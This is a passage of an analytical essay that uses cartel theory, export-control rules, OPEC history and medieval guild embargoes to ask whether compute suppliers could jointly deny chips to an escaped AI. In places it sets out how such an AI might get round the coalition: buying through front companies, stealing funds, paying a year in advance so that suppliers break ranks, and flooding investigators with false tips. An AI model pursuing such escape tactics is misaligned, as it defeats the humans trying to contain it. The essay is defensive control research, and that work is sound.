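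Two years after the Megaspeed investigation began, lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). An outside research firm could estimate how many chips had leaked in total while officials were still investigating who had leaked some of them. Similarly, a coalition that could see its AI running would know that someone was supplying it but might not know who.

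American policy also kept changing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allowed case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. Sellers had to list the remote users they expected in China and several other countries, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a summary of the rule. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, dates that requirement to November 2023.

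The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the current rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, and linked data centres count as one. By Nvidia's published figures, that is about 760 of its H100 chips. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

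Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. CyberScoop reports that the rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns or controls them.

An order for 1,000 H100s would exceed the threshold, so a supplier following this rule would at least check who the customer was. But the rule restricts customers by the location of their headquarters, which an AI doesn't have. The 90-day period for existing customers is also three times as long as the rental in the running example. BIS wrote the rule to slow down companies that will still be there in a year, but a rule against supplying an escaped AI would have to work within days.

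### Checks that might identify a supplier

Members could start by checking customers' identities, as banks already do and as the November rule requires in a similar form. These checks work well when a buyer's name or ownership is enough to identify it. But an AI would have to buy through a person or a company, and a check can confirm that a company exists and who owns it without showing who makes its decisions. Asking what the chips are for would help more. A three-person firm that wants $1.44 million of computing a month should be able to explain why, and someone could visit its office.

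Usage records could show suppliers which customers deserve those questions. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and roughly how heavily the customer uses them. It usually doesn't know what they are computing, and many customers would leave if it looked. Each company has records only for its own customers, but suppliers could send theirs to an independent auditor to compare, as the citric acid producers sent theirs to one office. Spector's reasoning suggests that such reports would be fairly honest if a later audit could expose lies. But an audit a year later would do little to deter a supplier that expects to be bankrupt by then. And a supplier that doesn't know it is serving the AI would honestly report that it isn't.

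Auditors could check some reports against electricity bills. A thousand chips running for a month use about a million kilowatt-hours, so a firm that owned only those chips couldn't pass them off as idle. It would have to name a customer, whom the auditor could then investigate. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same load would be about 1 per cent of the bill and easy to overlook. Small suppliers, which have the least to lose by selling to an AI, are therefore the easiest to audit this way, provided that the auditor knows they exist.

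Chip location tracking could help to find those still supplying the AI. A server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, and the time the chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If all new chips did this, regulators could keep a rough register of their locations and would notice when a large batch turned up in the wrong country or stopped answering. This would have helped against chip smuggling to China, but not against people in China remotely using chips in Singapore. It would also fail to detect an AI remotely using chips that were where they should be. Millions of chips already in use would lack the feature unless their makers could add it with an update.

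Rewards for informers look more promising than any of these against suppliers that knowingly help the AI. Many antitrust authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, to make members distrust one another so that the cartel falls apart or never forms. The same offer would strengthen a withholding coalition, because it would undermine the secret deal between the AI and its supplier.

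Suppose five people at the supplier know about the deal, which brings in an extra $12.96 million, and the coalition offers $3 million to whoever reports it first. The supplier would have to pay each of the five at least $3 million to keep quiet, or $15 million in all, so the deal would no longer be worth making. The more people know about a deal, the smaller the reward needs to be. But a reward won't expose an owner who runs the machines alone, or a sale that everyone involved believes to be ordinary business.

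Rewards would also attract false reports. The AI could write some of them to waste the investigators' time or to make honest suppliers suspect one another. The Philadelphia police received one false tip from a model that nobody had directed to act against them. An office with $3 million to give away would get many more. It should pay only for tips that lead investigators to machines running the AI.

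## What a cut-off AI would pay a supplier who breaks ranks

Any penalty or reward has to outweigh what the AI offers. In the running example, that offer is ten times the usual rent, a figure chosen for illustration. A real offer would depend on how badly the AI needs chips and how much money it has. Economists measure an ordinary buyer's need by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent.

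### Why elasticity drops out for a price cartel

When buyers hardly cut back as the price rises, economists call demand inelastic, and a cartel can charge a lot. Ivaldi and colleagues give the standard rule for the most profitable price. If p is the price, c the cost of one more unit and e the elasticity at that price, then

(p − c)/p = 1/e.

If a good costs $1 to make, the cartel's most profitable price is $2 when the elasticity of demand is 2, and $5 when it is 1.25. If the elasticity is 1 or less, the cartel gains by raising the price, at least until the elasticity rises above 1.

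Inelastic demand also makes cheating more profitable, because a seller who cheats takes the whole cartel's profit for one period. For the two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 and a joint profit of $100 a period, honesty was worth $125 each and cheating $100. If demand becomes less elastic and the joint profit triples, honesty is worth $375 and cheating $300, so both sellers still prefer honesty. Elasticity affects only the joint profit M, which cancels when the two payoffs are compared, so the threshold stays at d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

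Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that elasticity has no clear effect on whether firms can sustain a cartel, though it does affect how much the cartel earns. They add that firms with more to gain may try harder to collude, even at the risk of prosecution, but they call this an intuitive argument with no formal model behind it.

Elasticity doesn't cancel out for a withholding coalition as it does for a price cartel. A firm that cheats on a price cartel risks losing cartel profits, which grow along with the gain from cheating. A supplier that sells to a cut-off AI risks a penalty, F, and the loss of its honest business, V, and neither grows when the AI gets more desperate. If the AI's offer rises, the coalition has to raise the penalty or catch more cheats.

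### Why the first chips are worth the most

Stigler pointed out that buyers differ in how urgently they need a good, and that a cartel loses profit if it ignores these differences. A price cartel would therefore want to charge a desperate AI more than anyone else, whereas a withholding coalition asks its members to refuse to sell to the AI even though it would pay them the most.

How much more the AI would pay depends on its reservation price, the most it would pay for a given unit. Suppose it would rent 2,000 chips if they were free, 100 fewer for every 50 cents added to the hourly rent, and none at $10. If running the chips costs nothing, a monopolist earns most by renting out 1,000 of them at $5. The first chip is worth $10 to the AI, twice the monopoly price. This ratio holds for any straight-line demand. If a is the price at which the buyer stops buying, revenue at price p is proportional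 to p(a − p), which is largest when p is half of a.

A factor of two wouldn't matter much, but a straight line assumes that the AI buys nothing above some fixed price. Economists often assume instead that the elasticity is the same at every price. The quantity bought is then proportional to 1/pᵉ, where p is the price and e is the elasticity, so cutting the supply to a hundredth multiplies the reservation price by 100 to the power 1/e. The table applies this to an AI that used to rent 1,000 chips at $2 an hour and has only ten left.

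| Elasticity | Rise in the reservation price | Most it would pay per hour for one more chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | $20 |
| 1 | 100 times | $200 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | $20,000 |

These prices are for one more chip. An AI that had lost all its chips would pay less per chip for the full thousand, because the last few are worth only about $2 an hour each to it. If the elasticity e is above 1, the total value of the chips is e/(e − 1) times their usual rent. At an elasticity of 2, the AI would pay only double the usual rent for all 1,000. The tenfold offer in the running example requires an elasticity of about 1.1 or less.

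At an elasticity of 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite payment, which no buyer can make, so the limit is how much money the AI has.

Nobody has measured how elastic a fugitive AI's demand for compute would be. Its demand for the chips that run its last running copy would probably be inelastic, because nothing else can replace them. But an AI might mind a pause less than a person minds dying, since its stored weights would survive. It might then refuse to pay ten times the usual rent and wait for a better price, provided somebody would later restart it.

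A single chip would also be of little use to a large model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them. At $2 an hour each, 13 chips cost about $19,000 a month, so an AI with $1.9 million could pay a hundred times the usual rent to keep one copy running for a month.

### How much the AI can afford

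The table below shows what different offers mean for a supplier with 1,000 chips to rent out for 720 hours, if it has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and ignores the risk of disaster.

| Offer | The AI pays | Supplier's extra profit, g | F + V needed to deter the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the usual rent | $2.88 million | $1.44 million | $14.4 million |
| 10 times | $14.4 million | $12.96 million | $129.6 million |
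| 100 times | $144 million | $142.56 million | $1.43 billion |

Few companies could lose $1.43 billion, so fear of punishment alone would stop few of them from accepting a hundred times the usual rent. But an AI would need about $1.7 billion to pay that rate for a year, or $173 million to pay ten times the usual rent.

Earning that much from the chips themselves would be hard. When customers compete for chips, the rent roughly equals what the least profitable customer can make with them. An AI that did the same work as that customer would have little left after paying the usual rent. To pay ten times as much, it would need to earn about ten times as much per chip.

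This year's prices would make it harder for a cut-off AI to pay a supplier. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents have risen while the price of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, has plunged. Phillips attributes the plunge to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI that earned its money by selling ordinary work would pay more for its chips and earn less from its output.

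Theft would avoid this problem. An AI that stole $50 million could rent 1,000 chips at ten times the usual price for about three and a half months, and it wouldn't need to make a profit if it could use the time to copy itself or steal more.

The AI would also try to pay as little as possible. If F + V is $50 million and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the supplier will accept an extra $5 million, bringing the total payment to about 4.5 times the usual rent. If several suppliers are willing, they will undercut one another, and the AI will pay roughly what the least fearful one demands. A hundredfold offer makes sense only if heavy penalties have deterred every supplier who would accept less.

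Penalties that fail to stop a sale can still help the coalition by raising the price. An AI with $17.3 million could rent 1,000 chips for about a year at the usual $2 per chip-hour. If penalties push the price up tenfold, the same money lasts 36 days.

### What would lower the offer

A supplier cares about the money it gets to keep. Let m be the offer as a multiple of the usual rent and t the chance that the supplier keeps the payment. It gives up $1.44 million of ordinary rent either way, so its expected extra profit is

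g = (tm − 1) × $1.44 million.

If a supplier has an even chance of losing the payment from a tenfold offer, g falls from $12.96 million to $5.76 million, and the F + V needed falls to $57.6 million. If the chance of keeping the payment is only 10 per cent, g is zero and the supplier has no reason to sell, even without a penalty. For a hundredfold offer, g reaches zero when that chance is 1 per cent.

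Freezing accounts is one way to lower t. Governments can order banks to freeze money, and banks already have legal duties to look for criminal funds, so freezing wouldn't depend on chip suppliers keeping a promise. Cryptocurrency is harder to stop, although the companies behind some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. To spend it on salaries or a power bill, a supplier also usually has to go through an exchange or a bank. But investigators have to know which payments came from the AI, and a payment made through a front company at an ordinary price would look like any other.

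A supplier's doubt that the AI will pay also lowers t, but an AI with cash can avoid this by paying for each hour in advance, so that it never owes the supplier anything. At $20 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips would cost $20,000 an hour. Doubt matters much more if the AI has no money and can only promise to pay later. A supplier that sees a 1 per cent chance of ever being paid should value a promise of $1.44 billion the same as $14.4 million in cash, ignoring the delay. It has good reason to put the chance even lower, because an AI powerful enough to hand over $1.44 billion would probably no longer need the supplier.

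More efficient models would let the AI rent fewer chips, but they would lower its offer to a supplier only if it preferred to save its money. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that "You can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done." If the AI could manage with 100 chips instead of 1,000, offering ten times the usual rent would cost it only $1.44 million, and an F + V of $13 million would deter the supplier. But an AI with $14.4 million could spend it all on the 100 chips, offering a hundred times the usual rent. The supplier's extra profit would then be $14.26 million, slightly more than in the original example. More owners would also have enough chips to sell.

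### Cheating in a boom and in a slump

Rotemberg and Saloner found that cheating on a price cartel is most tempting in a boom. Ivaldi and colleagues show that predictable cycles make collusion harder to sustain than random ones do. Suppose two sellers face demand that is half above average in good periods and half below it in bad ones. If good and bad periods come at random, the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If they alternate, it rises to about 0.63, because a seller that cheats in a good period knows that the punishment will begin in a bad one, when there is less profit to lose. In longer cycles, collusion is hardest to sustain at the start of a recession, while demand is still high but falling.

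Levenstein and Suslow mention an important exception. Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak added capacity limits to the model and found that price wars during slack demand are most likely in industries where capacity is expensive and its limits matter most. Data centres are probably such an industry. An owner can supply secret customers only if some of its chips aren't already rented out.

A boom in demand from ordinary customers makes it easier for a coalition's suppliers to refuse an AI, because it raises the economic rent each supplier earns by refusing. An order from the AI makes refusal harder, because it amounts to a sudden boom in demand that only the supplier it approaches can see.

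For much of 2026, chips were scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush to rent them in the spring, as demand soared for Anthropic's models and open models. H100s for immediate rental were sold out from February to April, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, while contract rents rose from $1.45–2.00 an hour in November 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. The newer B200 rented for 28 per cent more in November than in May, according to data from Silicon Data in a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents on two-year contracts rose by only 14 per cent, perhaps because customers expected the shortage to ease.

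The next table uses rental prices for 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and assumes the AI has $14.4 million to spend on 1,000 chips for 720 hours.

| Nvidia chip | Rent per chip-hour | Usual rent for the order | The AI's offer as a multiple | Supplier's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $2.1 million | 6.8 | $12.3 million |
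| H200 | $6.88 | $5.0 million | 2.9 | $9.4 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $6.9 million | 2.1 | $7.5 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $7.8 million | 1.8 | $6.6 million |

The same payment is about half as tempting to an owner of B300s as to an owner of H100s. But newer chips do more work per hour, so the AI could rent fewer and offer more for each.

These prices are rough. EconoTimes doesn't name the index it used, and its H200 price looks odd, at more than twice the H100's for much the same processor with more memory. Advertised rents also overstate what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The $2 in the running example is now too low by either measure. At $2.95, a tenfold offer for 1,000 H100s would give the supplier an extra $19.1 million,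 and the coalition would need an F + V of $191 million.

The shortage may already be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on 30 November, describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. In *AI*, a newsletter post from the same day, Parekh (2026) says that SpaceX has cut its rental price for Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200 and B300) from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic is returning chips. Parekh also expects the new limits on Chinese customers to free up chips for others.

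A slump would weaken a withholding coalition in two ways. An owner with idle chips gives up no other income by renting them to the AI, so it would gain the whole of a $14.4 million offer, less about $100,000 for electricity. Falling rents also shrink V, the honest business that a cheat stands to lose. If a fifth of a rental firm's revenue is profit, a 20 per cent fall in rents wipes out that profit unless the firm can cut its costs. The threat of losing its honest customers would then hardly deter it from cheating.

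A slump also adds sellers. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had quietly begun looking for customers for their spare machines (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). These firms may not appear on lists of cloud companies, and they are eager to stop losing money.

### One large order

Christopher Snyder found in 1996 that a large buyer can break up collusion by concentrating its orders. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, this works because the sellers then interact less often and each gains more by undercutting the others.

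In the simple cartel model, a customer can break a cartel by placing fewer, larger orders. Suppose 20 sellers share a customer whose orders bring them a joint profit of $1 million a month, and the interest rate is 1 per cent a month. Each seller's share is $50,000 a month, worth about $5 million today, while undercutting the others would bring in $1 million once, so the cartel holds. If the customer places one order a year instead, the joint profit on it is $12 million. At 12 per cent interest a year, a seller's share of all future orders is worth $5.6 million, but winning the whole of the next order is worth $12 million. Every seller now gains by cheating, although the customer buys no more than before.

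An AI that wants 1,000 chips would be a huge customer for a firm that owned only a few thousand, even though it isn't a large buyer in the market as a whole. It could use Snyder's tactic by paying for a year in advance. At ten times the usual rent, the supplier's extra profit would be $155.5 million. The supplier would still have a 72 per cent chance of getting caught within the year, but it would already have the money. To deter the sale, F + V would have to reach about $217 million, compared with $129.6 million if the AI paid monthly and the payments stopped when somebody found out. The difference disappears if the authorities can confiscate the advance.

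The AI would need $172.8 million in cash to make this offer, and it would have to trust the supplier, who could take the money, switch off the machines and then claim the coalition's reward for reporting the AI.

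## How to punish a supplier who breaks ranks

A penalty deters a supplier only if the supplier expects someone to impose it. Game theorists call a threat credible if, after a breach, the punisher would do better by carrying it out than by letting the breach go. A withholding coalition will find it hard to make credible threats, because by the time it can punish a supplier, the AI has already used the compute and no punishment can take it back.

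Price cartels can punish a cheat more easily than a coalition withholding compute or power from an AI can, because they usually punish by selling more. When one member undercuts the others, the rest can cut their own prices to win customers back, so the punishment also helps their own business.

### Saudi Arabia's output surges

Saudi Arabia cut its output from more than 9 million barrels a day in 1981 to 3.175 million in 1985 while trying to hold up the oil price for OPEC, according to Bloomberg figures in gCaptain. Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, argue that the kingdom gave up when its profits fell below the Cournot level, what it would have earned if every producer had chosen its output independently.

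OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day, or 25 per cent, between August 1985 and the middle of 1986. Saudi Arabia accounted for more than half of the increase, and the price fell by more than half. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) shows that Saudi revenue declined only slightly, because the extra barrels nearly made up for the lower price. OPEC as a whole lost more than a third of its revenue, because it sold only a quarter more oil at less than half the price.

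Gately interprets Saudi Arabia's surge in output as a bid for a larger share of the market, not as a punishment. But a producer that loses little by flooding the market can threaten to do it again, and Griffin and Neilson find that Saudi Arabia then seems to have followed a tit-for-tat strategy, punishing members that cheated too much. When Saudi Arabia raised output again in 1988, the oil analyst Fereidun Fesharaki told the Los Angeles Times (*Saudis Step Up Oil Output, Spark Market Free-for-All*) that OPEC's big producers had limited power to raise prices but unlimited power to lower them. He was exaggerating, since Gately calculated that Saudi revenue would also fall at $12 a barrel and expected the kingdom to cut back at that price even if nobody else did.

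In April 2025, OPEC+ agreed to raise output in May by 411,000 barrels a day, three times the planned amount. Smith, MacDonald and colleagues reported in *OPEC+ shocks market with plans to boost oil supply, driving down prices* (2025) that delegates described this as a deliberate effort to lower the price and punish cheats. Kazakhstan had been 300,000 barrels a day over its target in February. The Saudi energy minister told the other members that the increase was only an "aperitif" if the cheats didn't improve. A month later, Astakhova and Ghaddar reported in *OPEC+ To Further Speed Up Oil Output Hikes* (2025), citing their own sources, that Saudi Arabia meant to punish Iraq and Kazakhstan.

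All these sources were anonymous, and OPEC+ had other reasons to pump more. One source told Kuwait Times that some members wanted to raise their output. Most observers saw the increases as an attempt to win back market share, according to S&P Global's *OPEC+ bets on market tightness with another aggressive quota hike* (2025). Punishment was probably part of the motive, since the delegates' accounts agree and Saudi Arabia kept repeating its warnings, but it's hard to say how large a part.

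The results were mixed. Iraq pumped 40,000 barrels a day less in June than in March, though its quota had risen three times, and by October it was within about 1 per cent of its quota. Kazakhstan's energy minister said he would put national interests first. The country's crude output rose by 239,000 barrels a day over 2025, according to OPEC figures in The Astana Times' *UAE Exit Puts OPEC+ and Kazakhstan's Oil Strategy to Test*. In October it was still about 8 per cent over its quota, according to estimates in Petroleum Economist's *OPEC nears output targets amid unsolved riddles*. Higher quotas make compliance easier, so Iraq's improvement may be partly due to its quota increases.

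The punishment was also mild enough that Saudi Arabia could afford to impose it and Kazakhstan could afford to ignore it. By July, OPEC+ had added only 160,000 of the nearly 960,000 barrels a day it had promised (ul-Haq and Hickin, 2025, *OPEC+'s extra barrels mostly made of paper*), and the oil price was back above $65 after falling below $60 in April.

### Penalties that don't supply the AI

A withholding coalition can't punish a defector by selling more, as Saudi Arabia has done in OPEC, because that would mean supplying the AI. It has to take away something else, such as the defector's money, supplies or honest customers.

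Some cartels have punished competitors outside the cartel. In 1992 an electrical carbon products cartel refused to sell graphite to an East German firm and undercut it with all its customers, so that it couldn't sell anywhere. Levenstein and Suslow (2010) describe the case in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*. They found that 36 per cent of the 81 cartels in their sample had acted to shut out competitors, for example by refusing to license technology or by starting a price war aimed at one firm.

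Whether chip suppliers would refuse to sell to a defector depends on the state of the market. In a shortage, a chipmaker that refuses loses almost nothing, because it can sell the same chips to the next customer in the queue. In a slump it would lose the sale. Rivals that rent out chips have more reason to punish a defector in a slump, when they have idle machines and gain by offering its customers a discount. In a shortage they have no spare machines to offer.

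Fines look more dependable, since whoever collects a fine gains by collecting it. But a voluntary coalition can't force a member to pay. It could ask every member to leave a deposit with a neutral firm in advance, which the member would lose by selling to the AI. The punishment would then need no further sacrifice from anybody. The forfeited money shouldn't go to the other members, because that would give them a motive to accuse one another falsely.

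### The merchant guilds

Medieval merchants faced a closely related problem when they boycotted a city. A ruler would promise to protect foreign merchants in return for taxing their trade, but once they arrived he could save money by leaving some unprotected, or he could rob them. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) models how merchant guilds kept rulers honest, and *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif, 2006) presents the model alongside the history.

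A robbed merchant could refuse to come back, but the ruler of a busy city would hardly miss one merchant, so the merchants had to threaten to leave together. Suppose that x merchants bring a city trade worth x × (200 − x) marks a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 marks a year with 100 merchants. The city takes 10 per cent in tax and spends 5 per cent on protection, so it keeps 500 marks a year. If it stops protecting the merchants, it saves 500 marks once. If they all leave for good, it loses 500 marks in every later year, which is worth 4,500 marks today at a discount factor of 0.9, so a complete embargo is a strong threat.

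An embargo makes breaking it more profitable. If only 20 merchants kept coming, their trade would be worth 3,600 marks, or 180 each instead of 100. They could also trust the ruler more, because with so few merchants left, losing any of them would hurt him. In the model, this city would treat up to 94 merchants honestly out of self-interest alone. Trade with 94 merchants is worth 9,964 marks, so if that many kept trading, the embargo would cost the city about 16 marks in today's money, far less than the 500 it had saved by cheating.

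An AI would attract suppliers in the same way, because it would offer more as its supply shrank and would have good reason to treat its last supplier well.

Greif and his co-authors conclude that a guild had to punish its own members. Membership was valuable because a guild often had exclusive rights over retail trade in its home town, and its members paid no tolls there. A merchant who broke an embargo could lose these privileges. Expelling him did the other members little harm and presumably left them some of his business. A Flemish rule of 1240 barred an expelled merchant from selling, lodging, eating or storing his cloth with the other members, and fined anyone who ignored the ban 5 shillings, which gave members another reason to carry out the punishment.

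The German trading towns learned over several embargoes to punish members who broke ranks. In 1280 German merchants left Bruges together with most of the other foreign traders. They returned two years later under a new agreement, but the city kept mistreating them, though it respected the better-organized Italians and Spaniards. In 1284 the towns stopped sending grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. Bremen's merchants refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every German trading post abroad. By 1307 the Germans could hold an embargo against Bruges on their own.

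When the towns, by then organized as the Hansa, boycotted Bruges again in 1358, they threatened any town or merchant that disobeyed with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, which belonged to the Hansa, and to Kampen, which didn't. Cologne refused them and Kampen accepted. Bruges gave in anyway two years later because Kampen's trade couldn't sustain a great trading city, but a single outside supplier could provide enough compute or power to keep a small AI running.

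*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) disputes this account, arguing that guilds needed to control who joined but didn't need to force members to observe an embargo. Merchants usually boycotted a city only until it compensated the victims, and in the paper's model a demand for compensation gives each merchant his own reason to stay away. The paper also shows that the original result depends on an assumption about how much a city saves by withdrawing protection. Some historians doubt that protection was the guilds' main purpose and think guilds colluded with rulers to restrict trade and share the profits.

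Even if von der Fehr and Harbord are right about the guilds, their solution probably wouldn't help against an AI. The merchants wanted to trade with Bruges again and had a price for coming back. A coalition withholding chips until people can make the AI harmless has no such price, so it would need the kind of punishment that Greif describes.

A coalition that withholds compute from an AI could punish a supplier who breaks ranks by cutting off its access to new chips, much as a guild could take away a member's privileges at home. A company that rents out chips has to replace them every few years, and only three or four firms make the best ones. If those firms sold only to companies that kept to the agreement, a rental business would be worth more if it complied than if it defected. This threat wouldn't deter an owner who planned to take the AI's money and retire.

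### Whether punishment holds cartels together

Levenstein and Suslow's later study gives the best evidence on what happens when cartels carry out their threats. It covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities have convicted since 1990. The average cartel lasted 8.1 years, longer than in most older samples, perhaps because cartels that collapse quickly are less likely to end up in court.

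The study used data covering 654 years of cartel life to estimate the chance that a surviving cartel would break up in the following year, and how that chance changed with the cartel's features. It estimated separate risks for two kinds of ending. "Death by antitrust" meant that the authorities broke the cartel up on their own initiative, while "natural death" included cheating, quarrels, new competitors and a member's decision to confess. When estimating one risk, the study treated cartels that had ended the other way as if they had dropped out of the data that year.

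Nearly all of these cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but only 19 per cent are known to have carried it out. Those that did were significantly more likely to collapse on their own. A third of the cartels had agreed on a compensation scheme in advance, and these were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that had sold more than its share by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the firms that had sold less.

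Retaliation may not have caused the breakups. A cartel usually retaliates because something has already gone wrong, and Levenstein and Suslow think the underlying disputes were often about the terms of the agreement. When a maker of insulated pipes rejected terms proposed by ABB, the market leader, ABB's reaction lowered prices in major markets by 20 per cent, but the firms kept meeting. The study also can't measure how much cheating the threat of retaliation prevented, because deterred breaches leave no record.

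The compensation schemes may also look more useful than they were, because Levenstein and Suslow counted a cartel as having a scheme if it had one at any time, and a cartel that lasts longer has more years in which to adopt one. The same bias would make retaliation look useful too, but the cartels that retaliated broke up sooner, so the bias can't explain that result.

In a preliminary paper, *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication*, Zhou (2012) used data on 135 cartels uncovered by the European Commission to test whether exchanging sales figures and making payments based on them helped cartels last longer. Fragile cartels might need such a system most, which would hide its benefits in a simple comparison. To correct for this, Zhou used the number of languages spoken by a cartel's members, since the junior managers who exchange the figures often speak only one.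 The simple comparison showed no significant link between the system and duration, but after the correction, the system made a cartel much less likely to dissolve.

That supports compensation, provided that language differences don't also weaken cartels in another way, such as by making members trust each other less. Zhou tried to rule this out. She also mentions a study of European cartels that found no effect from such payments, and an older study in which cartels with their own penalties lasted longer. On balance the evidence favours compensation schemes, but it is little help in judging whether a coalition could do without penalties.

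### Paying suppliers for what they lose

Price cartels can pay compensation out of their extra profits, but a withholding coalition would have to collect the money from its members or from a government.

Compensation for ordinary losses would be cheap. Suppose a supplier discovers that a customer renting 1,000 chips is a front for the AI, cuts it off and can't find another customer for a month. The supplier loses at most $1.44 million, which 300 members could cover by paying $4,800 each. A supplier that knows it will be compensated has less reason to avoid looking closely at its customers.

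Matching the AI's offers would not work for the coalition. Paying one supplier the $12.96 million that it gave up by refusing a tenfold offer would cost each of 300 members $43,200. But the AI could make the same offer to all 300 just by sending messages, and it would have to pay only a supplier that accepted. The coalition would have to pay every supplier that refused, which could come to about $3.9 billion for a single month. Suppliers could also invent offers.

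The coalition might do better to spend its money on the weakest members. Levenstein and Suslow found that a cartel was significantly more likely to break up when one of its members earned too little to cover the interest on its debts. General interest rates made no difference, so the financial distress of particular firms mattered. If a struggling firm were worth $20 million, 300 members could buy it for about $67,000 each. They would have to be careful about repeating this, because people might start shaky rental firms in order to sell them, much as the high price of tin led to more tin being produced.

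OPEC+ also has a compensation system, in which members that overproduce make up for it by pumping less later. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025), six members promised to pump an average of 434,000 barrels a day less than their targets allowed until June 2026. Kazakhstan, the worst offender, left most of its cuts until the last months. The method would be useless to a withholding coalition even if members made their cuts promptly, because a supplier can't take back computing that the AI has already used.

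### Firms with little to lose

No penalty can take more from a firm than it has. Suppose a rental firm is worth $20 million in total, and that its owner ignores the risk of disaster. In the compliance condition, F + V can't be more than $20 million, so refusing is worthwhile only if

12.96 ≤ q × 20,

which means that q, the chance of getting caught, must be at least 65 per cent. The table gives the lowest chance that would deter other owners from accepting the same offer.

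| Most that the owner can lose | Chance of getting caught needed to deter the sale |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| $20 million | 65% |
| $35 million | 37% |
| $130 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1.3% |

If the coalition caught 29 per cent of month-long rentals, as the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic might suggest, it could deter only owners with about $45 million or more to lose. Raising the fine above that amount would not deter owners with less to lose.

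Debt makes a supplier harder to punish. The shareholders of a limited company can lose only what they have put in, so if lenders have a claim on $15 million of a firm's $20 million in assets, the owners can lose only $5 million and the lenders bear the rest of the loss. A firm struggling to pay interest is therefore both tempted by the AI's money and hard to punish for taking it.

The 65 per cent threshold applies if the owner has already put the AI's payment out of reach. If the authorities could recover it, the firm would lose its extra $12.96 million as well as the $20 million, and a 39 per cent chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it. If the owner faced prison and would pay $10 million to avoid it, the threshold would fall from 65 to 43 per cent, even without recovery of the payment.

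A government could also require anyone who rents out 1,000 or more chips to find a richer company to guarantee fines of up to $110 million. The guarantor would have its own money at risk, so it would want to know who the customers were. The guarantee might be expensive, though. At 1 per cent a year it would cost $1.1 million, which is more than half the annual profit of a firm valued at $20 million, or ten times its annual profit. Some small firms would probably close or sell to larger ones, which would leave the coalition with fewer suppliers to watch.

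### When suppliers expect the AI to win

Part of the penalty is a ban on honest business in later years, which deters a supplier only if it expects the ban to be enforced. It may doubt that if it thinks the AI could soon overpower the coalition or become able to protect those who helped it.

A firm that owns 1,000 chips and earns $3.5 million a year is worth $35 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. If there is a yearly chance h that the AI makes the punishment meaningless, the present value of the threatened loss falls to about $3.5/(0.1 + h) million.

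| Yearly chance that the penalty lapses | Value today of the business it would lose | Chance of getting caught needed to deter the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35 million | 37% |
| 5% | $23.3 million | 56% |
| 10% | $17.5 million | 74% |
| 20% | $11.7 million | Even certainty isn't enough |

Only the firm's expectations change in the lower rows. Levenstein and Suslow describe the same effect in a cartel member close to bankruptcy, whose future is too short for threats of later punishment to deter it. If an AI looks dangerous enough, every supplier could start to behave like a firm about to close, and each one that sold for this reason would make the others more pessimistic.

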